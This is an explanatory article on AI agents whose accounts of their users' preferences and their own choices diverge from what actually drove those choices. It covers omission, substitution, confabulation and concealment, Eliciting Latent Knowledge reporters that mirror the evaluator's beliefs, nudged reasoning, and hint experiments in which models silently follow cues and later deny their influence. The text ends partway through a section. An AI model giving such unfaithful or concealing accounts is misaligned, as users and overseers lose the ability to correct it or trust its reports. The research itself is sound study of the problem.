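# Unfaithful self-reports when AI agents explain what they believe their user wants

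## What an agent says about its user, and when that account is unfaithful

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model (a program trained to produce text), that makes choices or takes actions on someone's behalf, such as booking hotels or buying groceries. To do this well, it relies on some picture of what that person wants. The person can ask the agent to describe that picture and to explain a particular action. The agent's answer is a self-report. Researchers call it unfaithful when it doesn't match what drove the agent's choice, as when an agent describes its user one way but chooses as if the user wanted something else.

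Suppose an agent books travel for a woman called Ruth, who is going to a conference in Lisbon and asks for two nights near the venue at under 200 euros a night. Two hotels qualify. The Alba costs 140 euros a night and is five minutes from the venue. The Miramar costs 185 euros and is fifteen minutes away, but guests rate it as much quieter. The agent books the Alba. When Ruth asks why, it says that she likes to walk to her meetings.

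A request like Ruth's leaves many details for the agent to decide. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, gave 28 language models the same hotel-booking tasks, built from 179 real properties in New York. The average price of the rooms they booked ranged from $247 to $393 a night, depending on the model. No traveller had asked for either price; the difference came from the models' own preferences about price and quality. Researchers can estimate these preferences from choices alone, as *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) also did for hotel rooms. Ruth's booking may therefore reflect the model's built-in preferences as much as anything the agent has recorded about Ruth.

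### Where the working model of the user sits

The working model of the user is whatever in the agent affects its choices by representing what the user wants. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, similarly count as a user model any user-specific information the system brings into a decision, whatever its format. They point out that an agent may never retrieve a stored preference, or may retrieve it without changing what it does. The definition used here requires an actual effect on the agent's choices. If the agent had a file containing the line "Ruth prefers quiet rooms" but ignored it when booking the Lisbon trip, that line was not part of its working model for that trip.

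An agent's information about its user is most visible in saved notes. In one experiment in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), the model's memory has separate fields for direct observations, preferences, personality traits, demographics and predictions. The model updates these after each message and is instructed to keep old entries unless a new message contradicts them. Conversation history can also hold information about the user. If a user named Ruth grumbled about the price of a taxi last month, the text of that chat may still be in the model's context. The model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can encode a guess about Ruth's income that nobody wrote down. Its weights, the numbers set during training, can hold facts about Ruth if a company trains on her data, and they hold general associations about people who write like her.

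The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides agent memory along similar lines, into readable text, model parameters and hidden states. According to *MAPLE* (2026), a user can inspect, correct or delete a preference stored as text, while a preference stored in weights lacks that transparency, and hidden states usually vanish when the session ends. Most production systems combine these forms. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) adds that memory in activations or weights is generally harder to trace back to the observation it came from. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports training a user's memory into a model's weights and proposes that agents keep recurring knowledge in the weights and recent facts in a text store. If companies adopt such designs, the readable notes will cover a smaller share of what an agent acts on.

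### Two kinds of report

"You like to walk to your meetings" is a claim about Ruth, while "I booked the Alba because you like to walk" is a claim about the agent. Ruth can check the first against her own life, but she knows only what the agent tells her about the second. She can easily confuse the two, because seeing a page headed "What I know about you" may lead her to assume that the agent uses that information when it books.

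That assumption is risky, since stating a person's preferences and acting on them seem to be partly separate abilities. *DynamicMem* (2026) tested five memory systems on simulated users over 15 months of simulated time. The systems became steadily worse at reconstructing a user's profile, especially the preferences they had to infer from scattered behaviour, but no worse at acting on it. The benchmark compared the systems' output with the simulated users' true profiles, so it does not directly measure what drove any choice, but it does show that a system's description of a user can get worse while its ability to act on that user's preferences does not.

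### Faithful, accurate and plausible

An account is faithful if it matches what drove the agent's choice, accurate if it matches what the user wants, whether or not that influenced the choice, and plausible if it convinces the reader. The distinction between faithful and plausible comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which complained that researchers kept conflating the two. Accuracy needs a separate term here because the agent can misunderstand the user.

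Suppose the agent's notes on Ruth include the line "short of money", inferred from a declined card, and this was the deciding factor in booking the Alba. Ruth does like to walk, so the reply she got is accurate and plausible, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the factor that decided the booking.

Now suppose the agent had answered, "I took the cheaper hotel because you are short of money." That account is faithful but wrong about Ruth. Her card had expired, her employer pays for the trip, and she would happily have spent the extra 45 euros on a quiet night. She may not enjoy reading it, but it shows her which belief to correct. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model can faithfully explain an incorrect output, and that a convincing explanation can hide a lack of faithfulness.

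A faithful account can also sound absurd. Five of the models that Kireyev tested took the first-listed hotel in 88 to 100% of tasks, whatever the hotels were like, so one of them could faithfully explain a choice by saying "The Alba came first in the list."

An agent's explanation can be accurate about the hotel and still be wrong about what the user wants. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang, 2026) describes a film recommender that suggests a prison drama to someone who watches warm, comforting films, and justifies it by the film's realistic depiction of suffering. The description is accurate, but it cites something this viewer avoids. An agent that recommended the Alba to Ruth for its lively bar could make the same mistake, even if the hotel does have a lively bar.

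Ruth cannot tell from her own reaction whether an account is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They suggest that this may be the worst case.

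### A counterfactual definition

To tell whether the note about money drove the booking, we need to know what the agent would have done without it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows the philosopher James Woodward in treating a causal explanation as a set of claims about what would happen if someone changed the state it cites. This makes unfaithfulness testable. An account is unfaithful if changing a factor it names leaves the choice the same, or if changing a factor it omits alters the choice.

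The first test for Ruth is to delete the line that says she likes to walk, keep everything else the same, and run the booking again. If the agent still picks the Alba, the reason it gave did not affect its choice. The second test is to restore that line, delete "short of money", and rerun the booking. If the agent now picks the Miramar, its account left out a cause. Moving the Alba further from the venue would be a weaker test, because a model may favour short distances for every traveller, so the result would show little about what it believes Ruth wants.

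*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, sets much the same two conditions as the definition here, calling them causal relevance and completeness. It also requires the reasoning to be sound. The definition here does not, because a true report of an unsound reason would then count as unfaithful.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned the idea into a measurement. Let x be a question, C a concept in it (a job candidate's age, say) and P(Y | x) the model's probabilities over the possible answers. The causal effect of C is

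CE(x, C) = the average, over alternative values c′, of D_KL( P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x) )

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another and equals zero when they agree. A second quantity, EE(x, C), is the probability that the model's explanations, for the original question and its altered versions, imply that C mattered. Faithfulness on the question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts.

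In their opening example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in 85% of cases and age in 62%, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. If its stated reasons had been the real ones, it would have kept favoring the first candidate, now a man.

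The score is a correlation, so it ignores scale. An agent that mentions the decisive factor in only one explanation out of ten can still score near the top if it mentions the idle factors even less often. Some unfaithfulness is unavoidable, though. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose something, because it only approximates the reasoning behind a decision, and they prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough to be useful rather than perfectly faithful.

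The definition gives the wrong result when any one of several factors would have been enough. Suppose the notes on Ruth contain both "short of money" and "likes old buildings", and either line alone would have led the agent to book the Alba. If only one line is deleted, the agent still books the Alba. An account that names either line therefore fails the test, while an account that names neither passes. Philosophers illustrate this with Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at the same bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the story to argue that researchers who switch off one part of a network at a time will systematically miss redundant causes.

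*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem with two switches. An input turns on both A and B, and the output comes on if either switch is on. Watching inputs and outputs cannot reveal which switch carries the signal, but turning on each switch by itself, with the input off, shows that both can. Mueller recommends this type of test, adding a cause where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. With Ruth, one would start from a profile that contains neither line, add only "short of money", and see whether the booking changes. Removing factors in combination also works, but there are soon too many combinations to run. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Mueller concedes that the effects of causes in neural networks more often add up, so that removing any one of them has some effect, and that as of 2024 nobody had demonstrated the pure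 Suzy-and-Billy case in a large language model.

Many models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer, and a product may show this text to the user or hide it. The steps often improve the answer because they split a problem into smaller ones. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), they play an important part in producing the answer and sometimes read like a logical argument for it, but they do not faithfully explain the computation. Ruth's agent could write "walkable, within budget, good" and book because of something it did not write down.

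Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that when the user asks "why did you book this?", the model answers with a separate computation run after the choice, and that nothing guarantees this computation draws on what drove the decision.

### Four forms of unfaithful account

A single sentence can be both an omission and an act of concealment, because omission and substitution describe what an account contains, while confabulation and concealment describe how it came about.

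An agent's account can be unfaithful by omission. Suppose the agent tells Ruth that the Alba is close to the venue and under her limit. Both things mattered, but so did the note about money, which the agent leaves out. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) defines omission as a failure to provide relevant true information, and uses a separate term, pragmatic distortion, for true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. That study is about deception, but an omission as meant here need not be intended to deceive.

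In a substitution, the agent gives a nicer reason in place of the real one, such as "you like to walk" instead of "you are short of money." The essay *Confabulation* describes a human parallel. A member of a hiring panel recommends Tim over Arya and cites Tim's confidence and experience, although Arya has as much of both. The real cause is a set of negative associations triggered by Arya's ethnicity and appearance. The respectable reasons make that bias harder to detect, whereas a missing reason might prompt a question.

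A confabulation is an explanation that sounds sincere but is produced without access to the real cause. For example, the agent picks the Alba because it is first on the list, then tells Ruth that it chose the hotel for its character. The term comes from the study of people. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients with brain lesions who give false explanations of their own behaviour but are not lying, because they believe them. It suggests that language models do something structurally similar when they produce probable text about causes they cannot access. The definition used here requires only that the explanation sound sincere, so it leaves open whether a model believes anything.

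Healthy people confabulate as well. In a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings favoured the rightmost and explained their choice by qualities such as softness or colour. Later authors dispute that position drove the choices. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, imagines three such shoppers who all say that they took the brightest pair. Sylvia chose hers because she thought it was the brightest, so she explains her choice correctly even though the pairs were identical. Roberto chose by position without realising it, so his explanation is a confabulation. Swati also chose by position, but she heard "why?" as a request to justify the choice and gave a generally good reason for buying stockings. Ruth's question is ambiguous in the same way. An agent may respond with the best case for the Alba when she wanted to know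 what had led to the booking.

Concealment means leaving out or denying a cause that the system could report. Here the agent's chain of thought contains "Ruth is short of money, take the cheaper one", but the reply she sees mentions only walking. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked for this pattern in 12 open-weight reasoning models answering exam questions that came with misleading hints. Of the 10,506 answers that followed the hint, 55.4% had words related to the hint in the reasoning text but not in the visible answer, and 11.8% had them in neither.

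In the larger group, a keyword search found the hint in the model's reasoning. This shows that the model had the hint available, but not that its reasoning identified the hint as the cause of its answer. These cases look like concealment because the hint appeared moments earlier, but Young hypothesizes that the gap is a by-product of training that rewards only final answers, and that the model doesn't intend to deceive.

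When no reasoning text mentions the cause, readers can't tell from the text alone which form of unfaithfulness they are seeing. Eftekharizadeh argues that the computation that wrote the explanation may never have used the cause, or may have used it without naming it, and that the omission fits both possibilities equally well. Telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

### Sanitized profiles and the user who corrects them

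Instead of asking about a booking, Ruth may open her shown profile, the page where the product describes her, and read that she enjoys walking, likes old buildings and makes bookings early. If the working model also contains "short of money" and "pays more when told that rooms are running out", but the page leaves both out, she is reading a sanitized profile, which is a shown profile that omits the unflattering, sensitive or commercially awkward parts of the working model.

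The agent's account of Ruth can be unfaithful without anyone intending to deceive her. A summariser limited to five lines may omit the two awkward ones. A model trained to be courteous may substitute "enjoys a good deal" for "short of money". If the guess about her income is stored in the model's weights, the model may have only the readable notes to draw on when it describes her, and it will confabulate a plausible customer from them. Even concealment can be well meant. A designer may keep the page from displaying inferences about money or health, out of tact or to protect privacy, while the agent still uses them to make bookings.

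Ruth tries to fix the problem by changing "enjoys walking" to "prefers quiet hotels" in her profile, and she expects quieter hotels. If the note about money decides her bookings, the next hotel will be as cheap and noisy as the last, and she will have less reason to suspect the profile because it now reads exactly as she wrote it. Each such correction makes the profile she sees more accurate about her, but no closer to what determines the agent's choices. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and this applies to users who edit a profile because of what it shows them.

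Deleting the source may not help either. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a claim in a profile can stay active after the interaction it came from is gone. Ruth could delete every message about the declined card, and the agent could still use the conclusion that she is short of money. If that conclusion is also stored in the model's weights, she won't find it there as a line of text.

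## Arguments for expecting the account and the choice to come apart

Four arguments suggest that the problem is more general than a flaw in the design of Ruth's agent, because they start from how language models work and how developers train them. They concern access, approval, function and the loss of a check that users normally have. None shows that every account will be unfaithful, and each faces an objection that limits how far it applies.

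### Access: the explanation may not be able to read the choice

The access argument builds on Eftekharizadeh's point that an agent explains its choice in a separate, later computation. Its other two premises are that nothing in ordinary training makes that computation use information about what caused the choice, and that a language model has learned from so many human explanations that it can produce a good reason for booking a hotel without such information. If these premises hold, the account will match the cause only when the cause happens to be a reason that people commonly give.

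The argument depends mostly on the premise about training. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model explains itself by the same process that produces its other outputs, and that this process includes no information about how the earlier output was produced. The post *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* adds that training objectives do not explicitly reward accurate reports of reasons, and that the human explanations in the training data often omit or misstate causes.

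Psychologists had made much the same argument about people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, proposed that people explain their own behaviour by judging which causes would be plausible, not by looking back at the process behind it. In their stocking study, shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet none of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it directly.

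To examine where people's stated reasons come from, Nisbett and Wilson turned to an experiment that Nisbett had run with Nancy Bellows. Women read a file about a job applicant in which the experimenters had varied five details, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The readers rated her on four qualities, then said how much each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgments. Their guesses closely matched the readers' reports, with correlations from 0.77 to 0.99. On intelligence, where people know what ought to count, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, at 0.98. On the other three qualities, the readers' reports correlated between −0.31 and 0.14 with the true effects.

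Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. The same standard would suit Ruth's agent. If a different model, given only her notes and the booking, also answers "she likes to walk", then the agent could have given its account without access to its own decision. The theory also predicts that accounts will fail when the cause is something nobody would regard as a reason. A hotel's position in a list is one such cause, and it decided most of the bookings for some of the models that Kireyev tested.

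The evidence about people has weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics also questioned the statistics, and one reanalysis of the applicant data found signs that the readers had access to their own reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. That may be a sound defence of introspection, but it would not help Ruth, who wants to know the cause.

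Models may also differ from people, because training can give a model knowledge of its own dispositions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applied something close to the outsider standard. The researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and found that the model's own explanations were better for predicting its behaviour.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found a possible reason why a model's report might not match its choice. They trained a model to choose products for fictitious characters with hidden preferences. The model learned to choose well long before it could report those preferences accurately, which it was never trained to do. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In models that reported badly, the learned preferences affected the choice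 most at layer 49 and the report most at layer 38. In models that reported well, both effects peaked at layer 38. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can report a preference only if it sits early enough in the stack for the parts that produce the wording to use it. If so, a model can choose competently for a user for some time before it can accurately report the preferences behind its choices.

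It is less clear what these results mean for an agent like Ruth's. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that an accurate report may come from a stored fact about the model's preferences, without any monitoring of the decision. Such a report would still be useful to Ruth as long as the fact stayed true. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers some reassurance on that point, because a model trained on fixed explanations came to describe its own shifted behaviour better than those explanations did. But this evidence concerns dispositions that training put into a model's weights, whereas an agent might form a guess about Ruth's money in the middle of a single booking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to that case. The experimenters injected representations into a model's activations, checked how its self-reports changed, and found that models can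 answer correctly about their internal states in some circumstances. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews this literature and concludes that such access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. The access argument therefore holds only in a weak form, in which an agent's account may draw on the real cause of its choice but the user is not entitled to assume that it does.

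Making the agent explain itself while it chooses would not fully solve the problem because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, a request for an explanation can influence the decision. Ruth might then get a faithful account of a booking that the agent would not otherwise have made.

### Approval: raters reward the account they already believe

Even if an agent could read its own reasons perfectly, training could still teach it to report something else. Developers often train AI models on people's ratings of their answers. A rater who reads an agent's account of what a user wants cannot see the working model behind it, so she rewards what looks right to her. When the working model conflicts with her beliefs, an account that repeats her beliefs gets the higher rating, and training pushes the agent towards such accounts.

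Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed this problem for the Alignment Research Center in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The developers add a component called the reporter and train it to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, using answers from people who watch the video. This training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A direct translator reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator says that the diamond is safe.

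As long as the people who label the videos are right, both reporters give the same answers, so the training data cannot favour the honest one. If the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator matches their labels better because it copies the mistake.

In Ruth's case, the hidden fact is in the agent itself, which has classed her as short of money. A direct translator would tell her this. A human simulator would tell her what she would conclude from the booking, probably that the agent chose the Alba for the walk. If Ruth also rates the account, she will compare it with her own idea of herself, which is probably firmer than her views about a diamond on a screen.

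A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose Ruth puts her willingness to pay for comfort at 8 out of 10, while the working model puts it at 3. The agent states a value *a*, and her approval falls with the squared distance from her self-image:

approval = −(a − 8)²

The best report is 8, which scores 0, while a report of 3 scores −25. The formula doesn't include the working model's value, so the best report would still be 8 if that value were 1 or 10. Ruth may well be right about herself, in which case the report of 8 is accurate but still unfaithful.

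Now add a penalty for departing from the working model, with a weight λ that sets how much faithfulness counts:

score = −(a − 8)² − λ(a − 3)²

The score is highest where its derivative is zero, which gives

a = (8 + 3λ) / (1 + λ)

The best report is 7 when λ = 0.25 and 4 when λ = 4. Its distance from the working model is 5/(1 + λ), so a heavier penalty brings the report closer to 3, but no finite penalty makes it equal 3.

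The larger difficulty is that nobody can apply the penalty without knowing the 3, and neither Ruth nor a paid rater who sees only the account knows it. A developer could show raters the agent's saved notes, and the comparison would be easy if the product's agent may consult only the profile on Ruth's screen. If the 3 exists only in activations or weights, someone has to find a way to read it first. There is also a risk that training will reduce the penalty by moving the working model towards 8 rather than the account towards 3. The account would then be faithful, but only because the agent had started to choose differently.

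Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties that would work without such knowledge, by targeting how a reporter computes its answers. One idea was to penalise complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a mapping from the AI's concepts to human ones. But if the AI's own model of the world is large and strange enough, the mapping becomes more complex than the model of a person, and the penalty favours the human simulator. A later idea, discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. A dishonest reporter can satisfy this by using the internal state as a random seed to pick among stories that a person would believe. These are worst-case arguments, in which Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can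 describe one plausible way for it to fail, so they leave open how often it would fail in practice.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about this worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The theorems cover agents that do as well as possible under any change in their environment and are trained on feedback that depends only on what the evaluator can observe. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the agent can learn how those mistakes arise, every such agent will report what the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some later, a training method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable agents may still produce one that reports what the evaluator believes. The first theorem seems more relevant to agents' accounts of what users want, because if people misjudge themselves in regular ways,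 for example by underestimating how much price influences them, a capable agent can learn the pattern.

The second theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but an agent could still be honest, and the best objection to the approval argument starts from that possibility. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible at first sight that a model that has already worked out the facts will most naturally answer by translating them into words. Ruth can check much of what an agent says about her, and honesty on those points might carry over to what she can't check. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) presents a method meant to encourage this. A model is trained under oversight of varying quality and is then asked in deployment for answers that an ideal evaluator would approve. For Ruth, the ideal evaluator would be someone who can see the working model. If no rater in training could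 see it, the method relies on the trained model to extrapolate correctly to a rater who can.

### Function: reasoning text contains what helps to reach the answer

An agent that writes out its reasoning before it books may also give an unfaithful account, even though the reasons come before the choice and the raters may never see them. Training on final answers teaches a model to write steps that help it reach good answers. Writing that the Alba costs 45 euros less helps with that, but adding "I looked at prices first because Ruth is short of money" doesn't. If the note about money can influence what the agent writes without being mentioned, the agent will usually leave it out.

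In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call this nudged reasoning. They see a chain of thought as a series of small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to backtrack, and argue that hidden information slightly biases these decisions. Ruth's agent might check prices before reviews, dwell on the saving, and stop before it gets to the comments about noise. Every sentence it wrote would be true, but none would mention her finances.

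Small biases can add up to a large one. Suppose the agent makes ten such decisions, and at each one the note about money multiplies the odds of booking the Alba by 1.2. If the two hotels were equally likely at the start, the chance of booking the Alba rises to 86%, although no single decision raises it by more than five percentage points.

Macar and colleagues tested the hypothesis by moving partial chains of thought from one prompt to another. They gave a model exam questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that pointed to a wrong answer. For each of the 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than ten percentage points, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the chain off after each sentence in turn, placed the fragment under the same question without the hint, and had the model finish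 it 100 times. Longer fragments led to the hinted answer more often, and the rise was usually gradual. Since the hint was no longer in the prompt, the reasoning text must have carried its influence. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that it reconsidered less.

Their second experiment is closer to Ruth's situation, because the hidden influence was a fact about a person. A model decided whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, and the researchers changed only the name on the résumé, to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. The name affected how often the model made certain remarks, and those remarks affected the decision. For instance, comments that the candidate was too senior made rejection more likely, but someone reading them would see an ordinary worry about seniority.

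These experiments used small models and a modest number of cases. Instead of being nudged toward the hinted answer, a model may have settled on it at once and then written reasoning that had no effect on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) looked for steps that durably shift the likely outcome by at least 0.1. The model's reasoning typically contained at least one such step without a hint but mostly contained none with a hint, which fits this explanation. But a threshold of 0.1 would miss all ten of the small pushes in the example above, so the finding doesn't rule out nudging. Under either explanation, the account Ruth reads wouldn't mention the money, but the difference matters for repairing the agent. Correcting the text should change the booking if the agent's reasoning is nudged, but not if the text has no effect on the choice.

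A model can leave an influence on its answer out of its written reasoning even when it needs that reasoning to do the task. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) examines medical diagnoses that a model had less than a 1% chance of getting right without written reasoning. The patient's sex still influenced some of the correct answers, and the text almost never acknowledged it. Needing to write should still make omission harder, because a model that can't settle the answer first and rationalise it afterwards has to write down at least some of its real working.

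Bürger and colleagues explain this by separating the reasoning needed for the task from the reasoning needed for the influence. A model may have to convert laboratory values in writing, but the patient's age can then change the diagnosis in a single step. Similarly, an agent comparing forty hotels by total cost and walking time may need written arithmetic, but the label "short of money" can change the result without any. They hypothesise that an influence will become visible when the model needs many consecutive steps devoted mainly to it, as it might if the agent had to work out from three months of receipts what Ruth could afford. The objection is therefore stronger for elaborate inferences about a user than for simple labels, but simple labels are also what a sanitized profile is likely to leave out.

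### The lost check: claims about what the user would want on reflection

If the agent says that Ruth wants a cheap hotel and she doesn't, she can correct it. This no longer works if the agent acts on what she would want after thinking it over. Such an agent could be useful, since many people would like help resisting a late-night impulse. But what Ruth would want on reflection may differ from what she wants now, so her objection doesn't show that the agent's account is wrong, and it can't expose an unfaithful account either. The agent could book the Alba because of a built-in preference for low prices and say that Ruth would want this on reflection, and she couldn't disprove this by pointing to what she wants today.

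The idea behind such claims predates language models. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a suitable state of mind. In *Facts and Values* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton held that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. Both accounts allow people to be mistaken about their own good, so Ruth's disagreement cannot settle the matter by itself, though neither account implies that anyone else knows better.

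Better training would not restore the check. Friedl and colleagues stress that feedback cannot depend directly on something the evaluator does not observe, and nobody observes a reflective wish, not even the person who would have it. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. If someone solved that problem, Ruth's agent would honestly report its inference about her reflective wishes, but she still would not know whether the inference was right.

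Claims about reflection do imply predictions that Ruth can test. If she would choose the Alba after careful thought, she should lean towards it once she has seen the noise ratings, the prices and her employer's travel policy and has slept on the decision. If she still wants the Miramar, that counts against the claim. She could also have the agent predict in writing, before the trip, how she will feel about the hotel afterwards. She can test whether the account is faithful by deleting a note and rerunning the booking, and this test works whatever she would prefer on reflection.

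Such tests work only if the agent states beforehand what information Ruth needs, how long she should reflect, and which question she is answering. Otherwise it can always answer that she has not yet reflected enough. In Harsanyi's version, the question is what she would prefer if she were well informed, while in Railton's it is what her well-informed self would want for her as she is now. The agent should not choose the information either. If it shows her the map but leaves out the complaints about noise, she may well come to prefer the Alba, and the agent's selection will have made its prediction come true.

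## Experiments that plant an influence and check whether the agent reports it

Deleting a note and rerunning a booking tests a single explanation, and it works only if someone knows which note to delete. Researchers avoid that problem by planting a cue in the prompt themselves. They then check whether the model's answer changes and whether its explanation mentions the cue. The main studies use exam questions or short lists instead of bookings because a changed answer is easy to spot.

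### How the experiments work

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which write out long reasoning before they answer. The questions were 498 multiple-choice items from two standard exam sets. Each test had four steps:

1. Record the model's answer to the plain question.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
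3. Keep the case only if the model has switched to the cued option.
4. Have a classifier read the model's reasoning and decide whether it acknowledges the cue.

The result is a simple proportion:

acknowledgment rate = (switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue) / (all switched answers)

Young used five cues that added text to the prompt and a sixth that only reordered the options. The five text cues produced switches in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, about a third. Nothing else in the prompt had changed, and the target was a wrong option picked at random, so a switch to exactly that option is good evidence that the cue caused it. The third step matters because if a cue doesn't affect the model's answer, there is no influence to report.

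To run the equivalent test on Ruth's agent, a researcher would record its bookings without the note "short of money", then add the note and record them again. For the trips where the agent switched from the Miramar to the Alba, the researcher would count how often it mentions money.

The method dates from 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that answer patterns in worked examples, or a suggestion from a supposed authority, could sway a model without appearing in its explanation. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to reasoning models in 2025. Young reports that when a cue had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

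### A user who is usually right

For an agent like Ruth's, the most relevant cues are those about the user. Mehta (2026) tested one in December 2025 for *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, a study of 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4. Mehta told the model that a user who is usually correct believes the answer is B, when B is wrong. This cue is about what the user believes, not what the user wants, but it tests whether a model will admit to going along with someone. In one part of the study, Mehta compared it with six other cues, using 110 trials for each.

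| Cue | Model chose the cued answer | Model mentioned the cue |
|---|---|---|
| A textbook gives this answer | 40.9% | 71.8% |
| A domain expert marked this answer | 14.5% | 56.4% |
| 87% of people selected this answer | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| A user who is usually correct believes this answer | 45.5% | 43.6% |
| A tag marks this answer as verified | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| A system message confirms this answer | 8.2% | 39.1% |
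| A label gives this answer high confidence | 11.8% | 36.4% |

As Mehta concludes, models followed cues about the user most often, although the textbook cue came close. But models mentioned three other cues less often than the user cue, which contradicts Mehta's conclusion that they report user cues least. With 110 trials per cue, the differences among these four could be chance. The comparison with the textbook cue is more telling, because models followed the two about as often but mentioned the user far less.

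These percentages count every trial, including those in which the model ignored the cue, so they don't directly measure unfaithfulness. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to say what GDP stands for, and a tag marked a wrong answer as verified. The model gave the right answer and didn't mention the tag, so its explanation left out nothing that had affected its choice. The study's main figure, that models mentioned the cue in only 20.7% of trials under ordinary instructions, also includes trials in which the cue had no effect.

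Mehta's counts of outcomes are more useful. In the 5,788 trials of the main experiment, models chose the cued option 1,281 times, and in 382 of these cases (30%) they did not mention the cue. The share must be higher under ordinary instructions, because in a third of the trials Mehta explicitly told the model to report hints. But Mehta did not first record how each model answered the question without the cue, so some of the 1,281 choices may be ordinary mistakes.

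After each answer, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. Under ordinary instructions, models said they had seen the cue in 99.4% of trials, and Mehta infers that they notice cues and choose not to report them. But the exam question was still in the conversation, so a model could find the cue by rereading the question. The result shows that the cue was available to report, which concealment requires, but not that the model had registered the cue while answering or could tell whether it had mattered.

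The counts also conflict. Mehta lists 317 trials in which a model silently followed the cue and then gave a denial when asked, but the reported confirmation rates allow for only about 33. The figures would be consistent if most of those models had admitted seeing the cue but denied that it influenced them. That would be worse for anyone who relies on follow-up questions, since Ruth already knows what is in her messages and wants to know which of them led to the booking.

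### Professors, earlier answers and stolen keys

Young's five worded cues cover a wider range of pressures. They are the professor's opinion, a claim that the model chose the same option in an earlier conversation, a data tag containing an answer key, a statement that the automated grader expects a certain letter, and an answer supposedly obtained by breaking into a database. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models acknowledged the earlier-answer cue in 35.5% of the cases where they switched answers, and the professor's opinion in 53.9%. The rates were 69.9% for the data tag, 77.7% for the grader and 79.4% for the database answer.

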